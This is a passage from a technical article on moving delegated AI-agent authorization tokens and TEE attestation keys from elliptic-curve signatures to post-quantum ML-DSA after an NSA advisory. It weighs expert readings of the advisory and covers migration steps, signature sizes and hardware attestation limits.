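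Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are weaker, how much an attack would cost, or whether it can recover signing keys. Experts have tried to work out the first point from the NSA's technical advice:

- Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, thinks 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. The NSA asks operators to look for these curves but accepts the larger curve P-384 and RSA as temporary substitutes.
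- Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The agency's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and long RSA keys, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack.
- Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that Chrome plans to stop trusting the 256-bit curve P-256 in the certificates that sign other certificates, while still trusting 2,048-bit RSA keys there.

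Old government guidance can't easily explain Chrome's decision, so Valsorda's reading seems more likely. But it is little evidence of whether an attack costs a thousand dollars or a hundred million.

This also doesn't mean that any token format is broken. JWTs, for example, can carry signatures from many algorithms, and the rules for linking and narrowing tokens stay the same when the algorithm changes. Macaroons don't use public-key signatures. A company needs to know which algorithm its tokens use and how quickly it can switch to another.

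### Moving Maya's chain to ML-DSA

ML-DSA is the NIST signature standard that Valsorda recommends as the destination. It has the same three operations as any other signature scheme, so R's eight checks don't change. The migration could go like this:

1. Maya's company creates an ML-DSA root key, and R stores it.
2. R updates its software to check both kinds of signature.
3. A, B and C create ML-DSA keys, and each new token names its holder's new key.
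4. R deletes the company's old root key and refuses tokens that name old keys.

In the first step, the company would normally sign its new key with the old one. But if an attacker can forge the old key's signatures, R might accept the attacker's key as the company's. It is safer to confirm the new key through another channel, such as the one the company used when it first became a customer.

During the transition, R should take the algorithm from its stored key or the parent token, not from the JWT's header, because whoever wrote the token chose the algorithm named there.

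The last step is easy to postpone, but it provides most of the protection. Valsorda points out that authentication is secure only when no vulnerable trust anchors remain. As long as R accepts the company's old root key, an attacker who breaks that key can sign a root grant for any number of rows, even if every legitimate token uses ML-DSA.

The root key should also move first, because an attacker who breaks B's key gains at most the authority granted to B. If B uses a new key for each job, an attack that takes a week comes too late to exploit B's key, but it could do serious damage if the root key lasts for years. R's other signed inputs, including revocation lists and the results from attestation verifiers, have to change as well, since a forged list could hide a revocation.

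The main technical difficulty is size. ML-DSA comes in three strengths, and even the smallest has much longer signatures than an elliptic curve:

| Scheme | One signature | Signatures for Maya's three tokens, as web-safe text |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curve | 64 bytes | About 0.3 kilobytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | About 9.7 kilobytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | About 18.5 kilobytes |

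With ML-DSA, the signatures alone exceed the usual 8-kilobyte limit for a web request header, and C must also send the permissions and proof that it holds its key. C would have to send the chain in the body of the request, or send it once and refer to it by its hash afterward. Public keys are long too, at 1,312 bytes for ML-DSA-44. Tokens therefore grow less in Asor's format, which includes only a hash of the holder's key, than in Niyikiza's, which includes the whole key. R still has to get each full key from somewhere, though.

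Encrypted traffic is more urgent in one respect, because an attacker can record C's connection with R today and read the invoices years later if the encryption fails. A token that expired at 11:10 doesn't carry this risk, because R won't accept it again. Valsorda therefore puts post-quantum encryption first for anyone who hasn't adopted it yet. Old signatures still matter for audits, because once an algorithm is broken, someone could forge a delegation and date it to last year.

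A company that adopts ML-DSA may later have to replace it too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though HAWK was not protecting any production systems. A cautious company could require two signatures on each root grant, one from ML-DSA and one from an older scheme, so that a forger would have to break both. Either way, it should be able to replace an algorithm without interrupting its agents.

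### Whether attestation keys can follow

A's policy program can use ML-DSA today if it runs in a TEE, because its delegation key is an ordinary software key. ML-DSA's longer public key is not a problem, because the attestation report contains only the key's hash.

The signature on the attestation report is harder to change because the processor makes it. Intel processors have traditionally used P-256 to sign SGX and TDX reports, and AMD processors have used P-384 for SEV-SNP. Neither company appears to have published a way to move existing processors' attestation keys to ML-DSA. A firmware update might be able to create a new kind of key, since security updates already change chips' attestation keys. But the maker would also need a new root key and new certificates, and any part of the startup process fixed in the chip would keep its old algorithm.

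Security chips (TPMs) have a similar problem. Garrett writes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, and that RSA signing is much slower. He estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in a TPM may still be safer than a strong key on a disk. Nobody outside a small group knows what breaking P-256 costs, so companies can't yet make that comparison.

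If someone learned to break the signatures on attestation reports, the result would be worse than TEE.fail. The attacker would need no device or server and, by also forging the maker's certificates, could claim any chip number, including one that TEE Anchor lists as safe. A company that has moved its tokens to ML-DSA but still chooses agents by their attestation reports could then name an attacker's key in an otherwise secure T₀. R would still hold the attacker to the grant's limits of 5,000 rows per query and ten calls.
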